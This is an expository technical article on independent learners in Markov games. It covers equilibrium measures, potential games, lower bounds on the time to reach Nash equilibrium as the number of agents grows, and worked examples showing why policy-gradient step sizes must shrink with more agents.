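# Independent learning in multi-agent reinforcement learning: how the number of agents affects the time to reach equilibrium

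## What does each agent observe, and what does it update?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in one environment, where each agent's reward may depend on what all of them do. Common examples are automated warehouses, road traffic and electricity markets.

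In independent learning, each agent observes the state of the environment, which all agents can see, and its own actions and rewards. It uses these to update its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. It never learns what the other agents did or how they learn. Each agent therefore needs a table over only its own actions, rather than over every combination of all agents' actions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. However, the number of updates needed to come near an equilibrium, where no agent would gain by changing only its own policy, still grows with the number of agents.

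The stochastic game model is much older than the theory of learning in it. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced what Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call the first general dynamic model of a game, and proved that an equilibrium exists when two players have opposed interests. In 1964, Fink and Takahashi separately extended the proof to many players with arbitrary rewards. Monderer and Shapley defined potential games, for settings without states, in 1996. Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared independent agents with agents that shared sensations, episodes or learned policies. Sharing episodes or policies sped up learning but required communication, and on joint tasks partners ended up well ahead of independent agents, though they could be slow at the start. In 1998, Claus and Boutilier distinguished independent learners from joint action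 learners, which also observe the other agents' actions. *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) still treats these as the main alternatives. Early results on independent learning were mostly discouraging. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, cite Tan (1993) and Claus and Boutilier (1998) for the finding that independent learners may fail to converge even on simple tasks. The standard survey is *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, by Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2021).

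### The game and its values

A Markov game, also called Shapley's stochastic game, has N agents, a finite set of states, and a finite set of actions Aᵢ for each agent i. At each step every agent picks an action, and their choices form the joint action a = (a₁, …, a_N). The state s and the joint action determine agent i's reward rᵢ(s, a) and the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′. The environment draws the first state from a distribution ρ. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as a reward now, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

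Agent i's policy πᵢ gives a probability πᵢ(aᵢ | s) to each of its actions in each state. The agents randomise separately, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities. Write π for the policies of all agents together and π₋ᵢ for those of everyone except agent i. The value function is the discounted reward that agent i can expect from state s if everyone follows π:

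Vᵢ(s; π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) | s₀ = s ]

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so a discount factor γ of 0.9 allows values up to 10. Averaging agent i's value over the starting distribution ρ gives a single number, Vᵢ(π).

To improve its policy an agent must compare its actions, and the worth of an action depends on what the others do at the same moment. Let Qᵢ(s, a; π) be agent i's expected return if the joint action a comes first and everyone follows π afterwards. The averaged Q-value takes the mean of this over the others' choices, weighted by their current policies:

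Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ; π) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ; π)

where the sum runs over all combinations a₋ᵢ of the other agents' actions. The result has one entry for each state and each of the agent's own actions, however many other agents there are. It is all that agent i needs in order to know which way to move.

### One round of learning

A round of the protocol goes as follows.

1. Every agent observes the current state s.
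2. Each agent i draws an action from its own policy πᵢ(· | s), at the same time as the others.
3. Each agent receives its own reward, and the environment moves to a new state. Steps 1 to 3 may repeat many times while the policies stay fixed.
4. All agents update their policies simultaneously, each from its own record of states, actions and rewards, and the next round begins.

An agent does not see the other agents' actions, rewards, policies or update rules. In the strictest version, which Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang call "radically uncoupled" learning, it may not even know that other agents exist. Daskalakis and colleagues' two-player protocol also limits memory: each player may store only a constant number of past trajectories and parameter vectors. Without such a limit, the players could use their sequences of actions to reconstruct the whole game in memory and then solve it privately, which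 would be independent learning only in a technical sense. They also define "strong independence", which rules out any agreement on different roles. Their own method does not satisfy it, because one player has to learn much more slowly than the other. In the games that later theory mainly studies, all agents can use the same rule and step size, but the theorems usually set the step size from the number of agents, so whoever chooses it must know that number in advance.

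Learning is difficult here because the other agents are part of each agent's environment, and they keep changing. An action that earned 1 yesterday may earn 0 today even though the rules of the game have not changed. Single-agent theory assumes a stationary environment, in which rewards and transitions follow fixed probabilities. For any one learner, that assumption fails at every update. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) still builds its analysis around this problem.

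Many theorems set aside a second difficulty, that of measurement. In the exact-gradient setting, each agent is told its averaged Q-values without error at every iteration. The name comes from the formula for the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change of policy raises an agent's value fastest:

∂Vᵢ(π) / ∂πᵢ(aᵢ | s) = d(s) Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ; π) / (1 − γ)

where d(s) is the discounted share of time that play spends in state s. Alatur, Barakat and He (2024), in *Independent Policy Mirror Descent for Markov Potential Games*, work in this setting throughout. It is a strong assumption. The agent sees nobody else's policy, but the number it receives is an average over everybody else's policies, and in practice it would have to estimate that average from its own rewards.

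There are two ways to measure how long learning takes. Iteration complexity is the number of simultaneous policy updates needed to reach a given accuracy ε. Sample complexity is the number of steps or episodes of play needed, and one update may require many of them. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proves an iteration complexity of order 1/ε² with exact gradients, and a sample complexity of order 1/ε⁵ for a version that learns from play and approximates values with linear functions. Making ε ten times smaller multiplies the first bound by 100 and the second by 100,000.

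### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

A joint policy π is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its own value by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. It is an ε-Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain more than ε in this way. It helps to give the largest available gain a name, the Nash gap:

g(π) = the maximum, over agents i and alternative policies πᵢ′, of Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π)

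So π is an ε-Nash equilibrium exactly when g(π) ≤ ε. (Some authors require the inequality from every starting state; here it holds on average over ρ.)

Learning produces a sequence of joint policies π⁽¹⁾, π⁽²⁾, …, π⁽ᵀ⁾, and the convergence theorems bound the average of their gaps, the Nash regret:

Nash regret(T) = (1/T) Σₜ g(π⁽ᵗ⁾)

If the gaps of the T joint policies average at most ε, the smallest gap is at most ε, so at least one of the policies is an ε-Nash equilibrium. Gaps are also never negative, because an agent can always keep its current policy and gain zero, so fewer than half of the policies can have a gap above 2ε.

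This guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because the good policy need not be the last one, and an independent learner can't tell which one it is. That would require comparing the gaps of all agents, and each agent has access to its own at best. Theorists settle for the average because the gap can rise as well as fall during learning, as *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) points out. This can happen even in a very small game.

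### Two agents and two actions

Suppose two agents play a game with one state and two actions, A and B. Each agent receives 1 if both choose A, 0.5 if both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently. Let γ = 0.5, and suppose agent 1 starts by playing A with probability 0.5 and agent 2 with probability 0.4.

Agent 1 gets a reward of 1 for action A when agent 2 also plays A, which happens with probability 0.4, so A's average immediate reward is 0.4. Action B gets 0.5 when agent 2 also plays B, for an average of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Under the current policies, both agents play A with probability 0.2 and both play B with probability 0.3, so the expected reward per step is 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35 and the value is 0.35 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.7. The discounted value of the next step adds 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 to each action, so agent 1's averaged Q-values are 0.75 for A and 0.65 for B. Agent 2's partner plays A half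 the time, so by the same calculation its averaged Q-values are 0.85 for A and 0.60 for B.

Each agent updates its action probabilities by projected Q-ascent, the simplest of the standard rules. It adds η times the averaged Q-values to the probabilities, where η is the step size, then moves to the nearest valid probability distribution. (The natural policy gradient instead multiplies the probabilities by exponentials of the averaged Q-values.) With η = 1, agent 1's pair (0.5, 0.5) becomes (1.25, 1.15). These sum to 2.4, which is 1.4 too much, so subtracting 0.7 from each gives (0.55, 0.45). Agent 2's pair (0.4, 0.6) becomes (1.25, 1.20) and then (0.525, 0.475). Only the difference between an agent's two averaged Q-values matters, so the 0.35 from the future that both include does not affect the update.

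Repeating the update gives this sequence:

| Joint policy | Agent 1 plays A | Agent 2 plays A | Value to each agent | Nash gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.700 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.550 | 0.525 | 0.791 | 0.309 |
| 3 | 0.694 | 0.688 | 1.050 | 0.338 |
| 4 | 0.959 | 0.958 | 1.840 | 0.079 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 0 |

The value rises at every update, but the Nash gap increases twice before it drops sharply. The gap increases because, as agent 1 plays A more often, agent 2 would gain more by switching to always playing A. The Nash regret over the five policies is about 0.205, and the best of them has a gap of zero.

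Even here, the agents may settle on the worse equilibrium. Both playing B is also a Nash equilibrium, but it gives each agent 1 instead of 2, and the agents end up there if both start with a probability of A below one third. If both start at exactly one third, the averaged Q-values tie and neither policy changes. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) proves in general that fully mixed equilibria like this one are saddle points, so a small push in the right direction is enough to leave them.

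The agents can also fail by never settling. Suppose agent 1 starts by always playing A, agent 2 starts by always playing B, and the step size is raised to 4. Each agent's averaged Q-value is higher for the other's action, so both switch completely, agent 1 to B and agent 2 to A, and their actions still don't match. On the next update both switch back, and the cycle repeats forever with a reward of zero. Each agent responds sensibly to what the other was doing before the update, but the other switches at the same time. Smaller steps prevent this but require more updates.

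### Games with a potential function

The coordination game is easy in one respect: the agents want the same thing, so there is a single number, their shared value, that small enough updates push upwards. A Markov potential game keeps this feature while allowing rewards to differ. It is a Markov game with a function Φ of the joint policy, the total potential, that changes by exactly as much as an agent's value whenever that agent alone changes its policy:

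Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

for every agent i and all policies. When all agents share one reward function, their common value serves as Φ, and this is the simplest case. More generally, as Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, observe, each agent's value splits into Φ plus a term that depends only on the other agents' policies. An agent cannot influence that second term, so in climbing its own value it climbs Φ, as does everyone else.

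Two versions of the definition are in use. Leonardos and colleagues and Ding and colleagues ask only that some suitable Φ exist. Alatur and colleagues and Sun and colleagues require in addition that Φ be a discounted sum of one-step potentials:

Φ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here φ acts as a reward function that is not tied to any one agent. Its largest absolute value is the potential range φ_max, so the total potential is at most φ_max / (1 − γ) in absolute value. Shared rewards satisfy both definitions. The narrower definition lets proofs assume more, and a bound that relies on the discounted sum does not necessarily hold for every game that meets the broader one.

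A Markov game can fail to be a Markov potential game even if the rewards in each state, taken alone, form a potential game in the sense of Monderer and Shapley. Leonardos and colleagues show this with a two-state game. In state 0 the first agent receives 2 and the second receives nothing, and in state 1 these rewards are swapped. Actions don't affect the immediate rewards, so each state is trivially a potential game, with a constant potential. But actions do affect the next state. Each agent picks 0 or 1, and play stays in the current state if the two picks match and moves to the other state if they differ. In state 0, then, the first agent wants to match and the second wants to mismatch, as in matching pennies, where each agent can exploit any predictable choice by the other. The game therefore has no deterministic equilibrium. Leonardos and colleagues also prove that every Markov potential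 game has one, so this game cannot be a Markov potential game.

The failure can occur even when the agents' interests are not opposed. In a second example, the agents broadly want to cooperate, but their actions determine how long play remains in the rewarding state. An exact potential would require part of each agent's value to depend only on the other agent, but here an agent's own policy rescales that part, so no exact potential exists. The converse also fails, because a Markov potential game can contain a purely competitive state. In a third example, the state that follows the competitive one repeats its rewards with the agents' roles swapped, so both agents receive the same total over the two steps. A Markov game is guaranteed to be a Markov potential game if every state is a potential game and the agents' actions do not influence the transitions. This condition is severe, because influence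 over the transitions is most of what a Markov game adds to a repeated one.

States cause one more complication, and it appears as a constant in most of the bounds. In the gradient formula, d(s) multiplies the averaged Q-value. If the current policies rarely lead to some state, the gradient there is close to zero, and an agent following it may go on behaving badly in that state for a long time. Yet a different policy might visit the state often and profit from it, so the agents can look settled while the Nash gap is large. The mismatch coefficient measures how bad this can get:

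κ = the maximum, over policies π and states s, of d(s) / ρ(s)

with d(s) computed under π from the starting distribution ρ. If play starts in some state 1% of the time and some joint policy spends half its discounted time there, κ is at least 50. If play never starts in a state that some policy can reach, κ is infinite. A gentler version, the minimax coefficient, replaces ρ in the denominator by whichever distribution makes the worst ratio smallest. It never exceeds the number of states, because a uniform distribution already achieves that. Etesami has since proved bounds with no mismatch coefficient at all, for a class that includes Markov potential games, though they carry other error terms, among them one for how strongly a single agent's action can shift the transitions.

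## Why do many agents make equilibrium hard to find in general?

The mismatch coefficient comes from the states, but much of the difficulty of having many agents appears even in games with one state. Ten agents with ten actions each have 100 individual actions in total and 10¹⁰ joint actions. An eleventh agent adds ten individual actions and multiplies the number of joint actions by ten. Alatur and colleagues call this exponential growth the curse of multi-agents.

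Some methods store information about every joint action. A joint action learner keeps a Q-value for each joint action in each state. With ten agents that have ten actions each, this takes 40 gigabytes per state at four bytes per value. A method that treats each state as a matrix game and solves it at every update needs such a table for every agent, and must also compute an equilibrium of the game. Model-based methods, which estimate the transition probabilities before they plan, need a separate distribution over next states for each joint action. Independent learners store values only for their own actions, so all ten together need 100 averaged Q-values per state, or 400 bytes.

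Memory, sample complexity and iteration complexity can all grow with the number of agents. Independent learning keeps memory small by construction, but the values in a small table can still take a very long time to converge. A mild version of this problem occurs with a single agent. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) report in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that many classical methods that avoid storing a model, including standard versions of Q-learning, need more samples than the optimum in some regimes. With many agents and unrestricted rewards, the time to reach equilibrium can be exponential in the number of agents. The theorems behind this result concern static games, which have one state, so an agent's averaged Q-values are in effect the expected payoffs of its actions. Markov games are at least as hard because they include static games as a special case.

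### Learning rules that ignore the others' payoffs

One obstacle has nothing to do with speed. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who adjust their strategies continuously in time. Each player sees everyone's current strategy and knows its own payoff function completely, which is far more than an independent learner knows. The only restriction is that the rule must be uncoupled, meaning that a player's adjustment cannot depend on the other players' payoff functions. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no smooth uncoupled rule converges to equilibrium in every game, even if every game under consideration has exactly one equilibrium. (They also require the equilibrium to be strictly stable, so that small displacements die out at an exponential rate.)

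Their proof for finite games needs only three players with two actions each. Player 1 earns 1 by choosing a different action from player 2, player 2 by differing from player 3, and player 3 by differing from player 1. In the only equilibrium, everyone plays each action with probability 1/2. If player 3's payoff for one of its two ways of differing changes slightly, player 3 is indifferent between its actions only when player 1 plays its first action with some probability y close to 1/2, so the equilibrium moves to (y, 1/2, 1/2). A rule that always finds the equilibrium must make player 1 stop adjusting there. But player 1's payoffs haven't changed, and an uncoupled rule can't use player 3's payoffs, so player 1 must also stop adjusting at (y, 1/2, 1/2) in the original game, for every y near 1/2.

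It follows that, close to equilibrium, player 1's speed does not depend on its own position, and by symmetry the same holds for the other two players. The matrix that describes how small displacements evolve therefore has zeros on its diagonal. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, so here they add up to zero. Displacements die out only if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, which is impossible when the eigenvalues add up to zero.

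This theorem covers deterministic, smooth rules without memory. Hart and Mas-Colell's follow-up, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, showed that random experimentation and a memory of the last two periods are enough to reach a pure equilibrium, in which nobody randomises, whenever one exists. However, such procedures search through combinations of actions, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of players. This left open whether a different procedure could be fast.

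### How much must the players tell each other?

*The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures* (Hart and Mansour, 2007; journal version *How long to equilibrium?*, 2010) shows that the worst-case time to reach an exact Nash equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of players. In its model, each player initially knows only its own payoff function. In every round all players act and everyone sees the joint action, so players can communicate through their actions. Memory and computation are unlimited, and the players may follow any procedure, including a fully cooperative one. With N players and two actions each, reaching an exact equilibrium, whether pure or mixed, takes on the order of 2ᴺ bits of communication in the worst case. The players transmit at most N bits per round, so they need at least on the order of 2ᴺ/N rounds.

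For mixed equilibria, the proof uses a large family of games that differ only in player 2's payoffs, so player 1 starts each game with the same information. Player 2's payoffs include a bonus that depends on the actions of players 3 to N. The equilibrium probability for player 1 is 1/(2 − μ), where μ is the average bonus over all combinations of those actions. Hart and Mansour assign a different prime p to each of the 2ᴺ⁻² combinations and set its bonus to either 0 or 1/p. Each choice of bonuses therefore gives a different average, so player 1 must end with a different probability in each game. To tell the games apart, player 1 must receive 2ᴺ⁻² bits. With 30 players, this is about 268 million bits, or 9 million rounds.

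The size of the payoff tables alone does not explain the bound, because Hart and Mansour show that the same players can reach a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal may coordinate their actions, with communication that grows only polynomially in N. A serious limitation is that the proof for mixed equilibria depends on the exact digits of one player's probability. A learner that accepts an error of 0.01 doesn't need those digits, and Hart and Mansour say that their techniques do not seem able to handle approximate equilibria.

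### Approximate equilibria are hard too

Babichenko (2013), in *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria*, bounded the number of queries needed to find an approximate equilibrium. In each query, the algorithm names a joint action and receives every player's payoff for it. The algorithm has no other access to the game, but it may use randomness, and computation is again free. Babichenko proved that for some constant ε, finding a well-supported equilibrium in N-player games with two actions per player requires 2^Ω(N) queries, meaning at least 2^(cN) for some constant c > 0. In a well-supported equilibrium, every action a player uses is within ε of its best one. An ordinary ε-Nash equilibrium also allows a small probability of bad actions, and Babichenko's bound holds for it only when ε shrinks like 1/N.

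The proof constructs a game in which finding an equilibrium means finding the end of a long path. The path runs through the corners of a high-dimensional cube, and a query about a corner reveals only whether the path visits it and, if so, the corners before and after. Finding the end takes exponentially many queries. A construction by Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis turns the path into a continuous function f whose approximate fixed points, where f(x) is close to x, lie only near the end of the path. Babichenko then turns f into a game with two players, a copier and a mover, for each coordinate of x. The copiers' numbers together form the point x. Each copier earns most by matching its mover's number, and each mover earns most by playing its coordinate of f(x). At equilibrium, x must therefore be close to f(x), so anyone who finds an equilibrium has also found the end of the path.

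Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that finding an ordinary ε-Nash equilibrium also takes 2^Ω(N) queries at constant ε, even if a small constant fraction of the players may behave arbitrarily badly. In the earlier construction, f may noticeably shift a point that isn't a fixed point in only one coordinate, so perhaps only one player has much to gain by deviating. Rubinstein encoded the corners of the path with an error-correcting code, so that any two of them differ in a constant fraction of their coordinates. Away from the end of the path, f then shifts x noticeably in many coordinates, so many players can gain.

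These bounds apply to learning because a learning rule is also an algorithm that queries payoffs. Babichenko points out that most standard rules need only what each player's m actions would have earned against the others' latest choices, which is Nm payoffs per round. If such a rule reached a well-supported equilibrium in T rounds, it would have used NmT queries, so T must also be exponential. Babichenko extends the argument to rules that use expected payoffs against mixed strategies, as in the exact-gradient setting, provided that they respond continuously to those payoffs. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that N players with two actions each must exchange 2^Ω(N) bits to find an ε-equilibrium for constant ε. *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2018) explains that the communication required matches, up to a logarithmic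 factor, the number of rounds that the fastest uncoupled procedure needs. Uncoupled learning therefore cannot be fast in general games, even when the equilibrium need only be approximate.

The constants are very weak, though. Babichenko's exponent for two-action games is N/22170, with an ε of about one in 14 million, so adding 22,170 players only doubles the bound. The theorems establish how the difficulty of finding an equilibrium grows in the worst case, but they provide very little information about a particular game with ten or a hundred agents.

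### PPAD

Another line of work measures the time needed to compute an equilibrium when the whole game is written out in advance. PPAD is the class of search problems that reduce to finding another end of a path in an exponentially large graph, given one end and a quick rule for computing each point's neighbours. These problems always have a solution, but computer scientists generally expect that no polynomial-time method can always find one.

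Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that computing a Nash equilibrium with four or more players is PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD. Others extended the result to three players, and *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) extended it to two. Since the problem is already PPAD-complete with two players, the difficulty can't come from the number of agents alone. These hardness results assume that PPAD-complete problems have no fast algorithm, whereas the query and communication bounds don't need this assumption.

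The number of agents matters more when a constant error is acceptable. For two players with n actions each, an algorithm by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta finds an ε-Nash equilibrium in time n^O(log n), which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential. Rubinstein showed that this is close to the best possible if PPAD problems take exponential time, though *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) calls the plausibility of that assumption "far from clear". *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2014) proves that for many-player games with short descriptions, the problem is PPAD-hard even at constant ε. Such games matter because a large real system rarely has 2ᴺ unrelated payoffs. Goldberg and Roth found that a polynomial number of queries is enough for these games, but their algorithm still takes exponential time to process the answers.

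### How a potential function avoids these bounds

In the three-player game above, suppose two players start with the same action and the third with the other one. The players then switch actions one at a time, and only when switching raises their own payoff. At each step, exactly one player can gain by switching, and the switch raises that player's payoff by 1 and lowers another player's by 1. After six switches, the players are back to their starting actions. The game cannot have a potential function, because the function would have to rise by 6 over these six switches and also return to its starting value.

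This exponential growth can't happen in a game with a potential φ. Whenever one player gains more than ε by switching actions, φ rises by more than ε, and φ has a limited range. If all players share a reward between 0 and 1, that reward is the potential, so there can be at most 1/ε such switches. For ε = 0.01, the limit is 100 switches, whether there are ten players or ten thousand. If the players' rewards differ but still lie between 0 and 1, the range of φ is at most N, the number of players. This is because we can get from any joint action to any other by changing each player's action at most once, and each change moves φ by at most 1. The bound is then N/ε, which grows only linearly with the number of players.

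This argument needs the players to take turns, and independent learners update simultaneously. What carries over is the link between equilibria and stationary points, where no small change of x raises φ to first order. Let x stand for the mixed strategies of all players. Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization*, write the link as an identity:

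max over x′ of ⟨x′ − x, ∇φ(x)⟩ = Σᵢ (the most that player i can gain by deviating alone)

The left side measures how far x is from being stationary. No term on the right is negative, so if the sum is at most ε, each gain is too, and x is an ε-Nash equilibrium. The identity holds because a player's expected payoff is linear in its own strategy, so a player that can't gain from a small change can't gain from a large one either. In Markov potential games the values are no longer linear, and converting between the two sides introduces the mismatch coefficient. Finding an approximate stationary point of a single smooth, bounded function is much easier than finding a fixed point of an arbitrary function, because gradient ascent with small enough steps keeps raising the function until it reaches an approximate stationary point.

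The hidden path also no longer makes equilibrium hard to find. If φ had to rise along a path of 2ᴺ steps, it would rise by at most N/2ᴺ per step on average, because its range is limited. At ε = 0.01, a learner could stop at almost any point on the path, since almost no agent could gain 0.01 by deviating.

### Where the hardness returns

If ε is as small as 2⁻ᴺ, the bound N/ε is exponential in N again. This reflects a real difficulty in congestion games, where players choose resources, such as roads, whose cost depends on how many players use them. Every such game has a potential. In *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games*, Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020) proved that finding any Nash equilibrium of a congestion game, pure or mixed, is complete for the class of problems that lie in both PPAD and PLS, the corresponding class for local search. The problem is also equivalent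 to finding stationary points of a smooth function to exponential precision. A polynomial-time method is therefore unlikely, though the evidence is weaker than for general games, since these problems might be easy even if PPAD as a whole is hard. In *Communication complexity of Nash equilibrium in potential games*, Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020) proved an unconditional bound: a potential game with N players and two actions each can require 2^Ω(√N) bits of communication, even if an exponentially small error is allowed.

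Pure equilibria are also hard to find. *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2023) notes that sequences of improving switches can be exponentially long, even when players ignore improvements below a constant factor. The 1/ε argument still holds because it measures gains in absolute terms, while costs in these games can differ by exponential factors. The paper calls the hard cases "fragile".

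Learning rarely requires exponentially small errors. A more practical concern is that a potential makes fast learning possible but doesn't guarantee it for every learning rule. In fictitious play, each player chooses its best response to the others' average past behaviour. *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) constructs a potential game with N players and two actions each in which fictitious play takes 2^Ω(2ᴺ) rounds to reach accuracy 2⁻ᴺ, while trying every joint action once would take only 2ᴺ. The paper also proves that multiplicative weights, the static-game form of the natural policy gradient, can need exponentially many rounds in the number of actions, even with only two players and a polynomially small error. With small enough steps, this rule never lowers the potential, but it can raise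 it extremely slowly.

Learning can stall because players keep counting old results. An action that did badly early on has to make up its whole deficit before the player uses it again, even if it has since become the best one. Regret matching, which plays actions in proportion to how much the player regrets not having used them, can stall in this way for exponentially many rounds. A variant called regret matching⁺ differs only in resetting negative regrets to zero after every round, and Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues proved a bound of order 1/ε⁴ on the number of rounds it needs.

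## Why does ordinary policy gradient need more iterations as agents are added?

When one agent in a Markov potential game improves its own value while the others keep their policies fixed, the potential rises by the same amount. Independent learners all update at once, so the potential can fall even if each agent's update would have raised it on its own. Smaller steps prevent this, and the steps have to shrink as agents are added.

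### The go-or-wait game

Suppose N agents play a game once, so there is one state and γ = 0. Each agent can go or wait, like drivers at a junction. Every agent receives a reward of 1 if exactly one goes, 0.5 if all wait, and 0 if two or more go. Because the agents all receive the same reward, it serves as the potential.

Every agent starts by waiting. An agent that went alone would earn 1, so every agent has an averaged Q-value of 1 for going and 0.5 for waiting, however many agents there are. A projected step with η = 0.4 first changes the probabilities of going and waiting from (0, 1) to (0.4, 1.2). Their sum exceeds 1 by 0.6, so the projection subtracts 0.3 from each, giving (0.1, 0.9). Every agent now goes with probability p = 0.1. For other small step sizes, the same calculation gives p = η/4.

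The expected reward is half the chance that all agents wait, plus the chance that exactly one goes:

0.5 (1 − p)ᴺ + N p (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹

For p = 0.1 this gives:

- N = 2: 0.5 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.405 + 0.180 = 0.585
- N = 10: 0.5 × 0.3487 + 10 × 0.1 × 0.3874 ≈ 0.562
- N = 50: 0.5 × 0.0052 + 50 × 0.1 × 0.0057 ≈ 0.031

Two agents improve on their starting reward of 0.5, and ten agents improve slightly less. With 50 agents, five go at once on average, and the expected reward falls almost to zero. If the 50 agents use η = 0.08 instead, each goes with probability 0.02, and the expected reward is 0.5 × 0.3642 + 50 × 0.02 × 0.3716 ≈ 0.554.

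The 50 agents with the larger step don't recover quickly either. At p = 0.1, collisions are so common that neither action earns much (0.006 for going and 0.034 for waiting), so the second update lowers p only to 0.094. By the seventh update, p has fallen to 0.0004. Going then looks attractive again, and the eighth update raises p back to 0.094.

With η = 0.08 the agents do settle, at p = 1/99, where going and waiting are equally good and the expected reward is 0.608. This is a Nash equilibrium, but a poor one, since they would earn 1 if one of them always went and the rest always waited. They can't reach that outcome because they all start with the same policy, receive the same averaged Q-values and so remain identical. The equilibrium at p = 1/99 is a saddle point, so a small initial difference between the agents would move them away from it.

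If N is large and p = x/N, the expected reward is close to (0.5 + x)e⁻ˣ, which exceeds 0.5 only while x is below about 1.26. Since p = η/4, the first update helps only if the step size η is below about 5/N, so a step size that works for ten agents can fail for a hundred.

### Splitting an update into two terms

Alatur and colleagues prove that a step size proportional to 1/N is always small enough, provided that the range of the potential and the number of actions per agent stay fixed. Write π for the old joint policy, π′ for the new one, and Δᵢ(s) for the change in agent i's action probabilities in state s. The proof starts from the performance difference lemma, a standard identity in reinforcement learning:

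Φ(π′) − Φ(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σₛ d′(s) Σₐ [π′(a | s) − π(a | s)] Q_φ(s, a; π)

Here d′(s) is the discounted share of time spent in state s under the new policies, and Q_φ is the Q-value when the reward is the one-step potential φ.

The expression in square brackets is a change in the probability of a joint action. To break it into individual changes, imagine that the agents switch to their new policies one at a time, in the order 1 to N. When agent i switches, agents 1 to i − 1 have already done so and the rest have not. The N individual changes add up exactly to the joint change. Let Q̃ᵢ be the average of Q_φ over this half-updated group. Agent i, however, chose its update using Q̄ᵢ, which averages over everyone's old policies. (Agent i computes Q̄ᵢ from its own rewards. In a Markov potential game, using φ instead changes all its entries in a state by the same constant, which cancels because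 the entries of Δᵢ sum to zero.) Adding and subtracting Q̄ᵢ splits the change in the potential into two terms, A + B:

A = 1/(1 − γ) · Σₛ d′(s) Σᵢ ⟨Δᵢ(s), Q̄ᵢ(s, ·)⟩

B = 1/(1 − γ) · Σₛ d′(s) Σᵢ ⟨Δᵢ(s), Q̃ᵢ(s, ·) − Q̄ᵢ(s, ·)⟩

The angle brackets mean that we multiply matching entries and add the results. Term A is the sum of the gains each agent would get if only it changed its policy. Term B is the error in that sum, which arises because all the agents change their policies at once.

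In the go-or-wait game, each agent expects to gain p × (1 − 0.5), so A = 0.5Np. Subtracting this from the actual change in reward gives B:

| Agents | Step size | Expected gain (A) | Error from moving at once (B) | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.100 | −0.015 | 0.085 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.500 | −0.438 | 0.062 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 2.500 | −2.969 | −0.469 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.500 | −0.446 | 0.054 |

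With η = 0.4, the expected gains of the 50 agents add up to 2.5, although the game's reward never exceeds 1. The sum is too high because each gain is calculated as if that agent were the only one to go. If two agents go, adding their gains of 0.5 each to the original 0.5 predicts a reward of 1.5, but the actual reward is 0. Each pair therefore contributes an error of about −1.5p², where p² is the probability that both go. There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so for small p, B is roughly −0.75N(N − 1)p². As agents are added, this error grows with the number of pairs, which is faster than the expected gain grows, since that is only proportional to the number of agents.

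### Bounding the two terms

A projected step has a second description that makes term A easy to bound. In each state, agent i's new policy is the distribution q that maximises

⟨q, Q̄ᵢ⟩ − ‖q − πᵢ‖² / (2η)

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. The agent looks for high averaged Q-values but pays a penalty for moving away from its old policy. Updates of this form are called policy mirror descent, and projected Q-ascent is the version that measures distance in the Euclidean way. Keeping the old policy would score ⟨πᵢ, Q̄ᵢ⟩, and the new policy must score at least as much, so

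⟨Δᵢ, Q̄ᵢ⟩ ≥ ‖Δᵢ‖² / (2η)

Term A is therefore never negative, and a smaller step size guarantees more gain for a given amount of movement.

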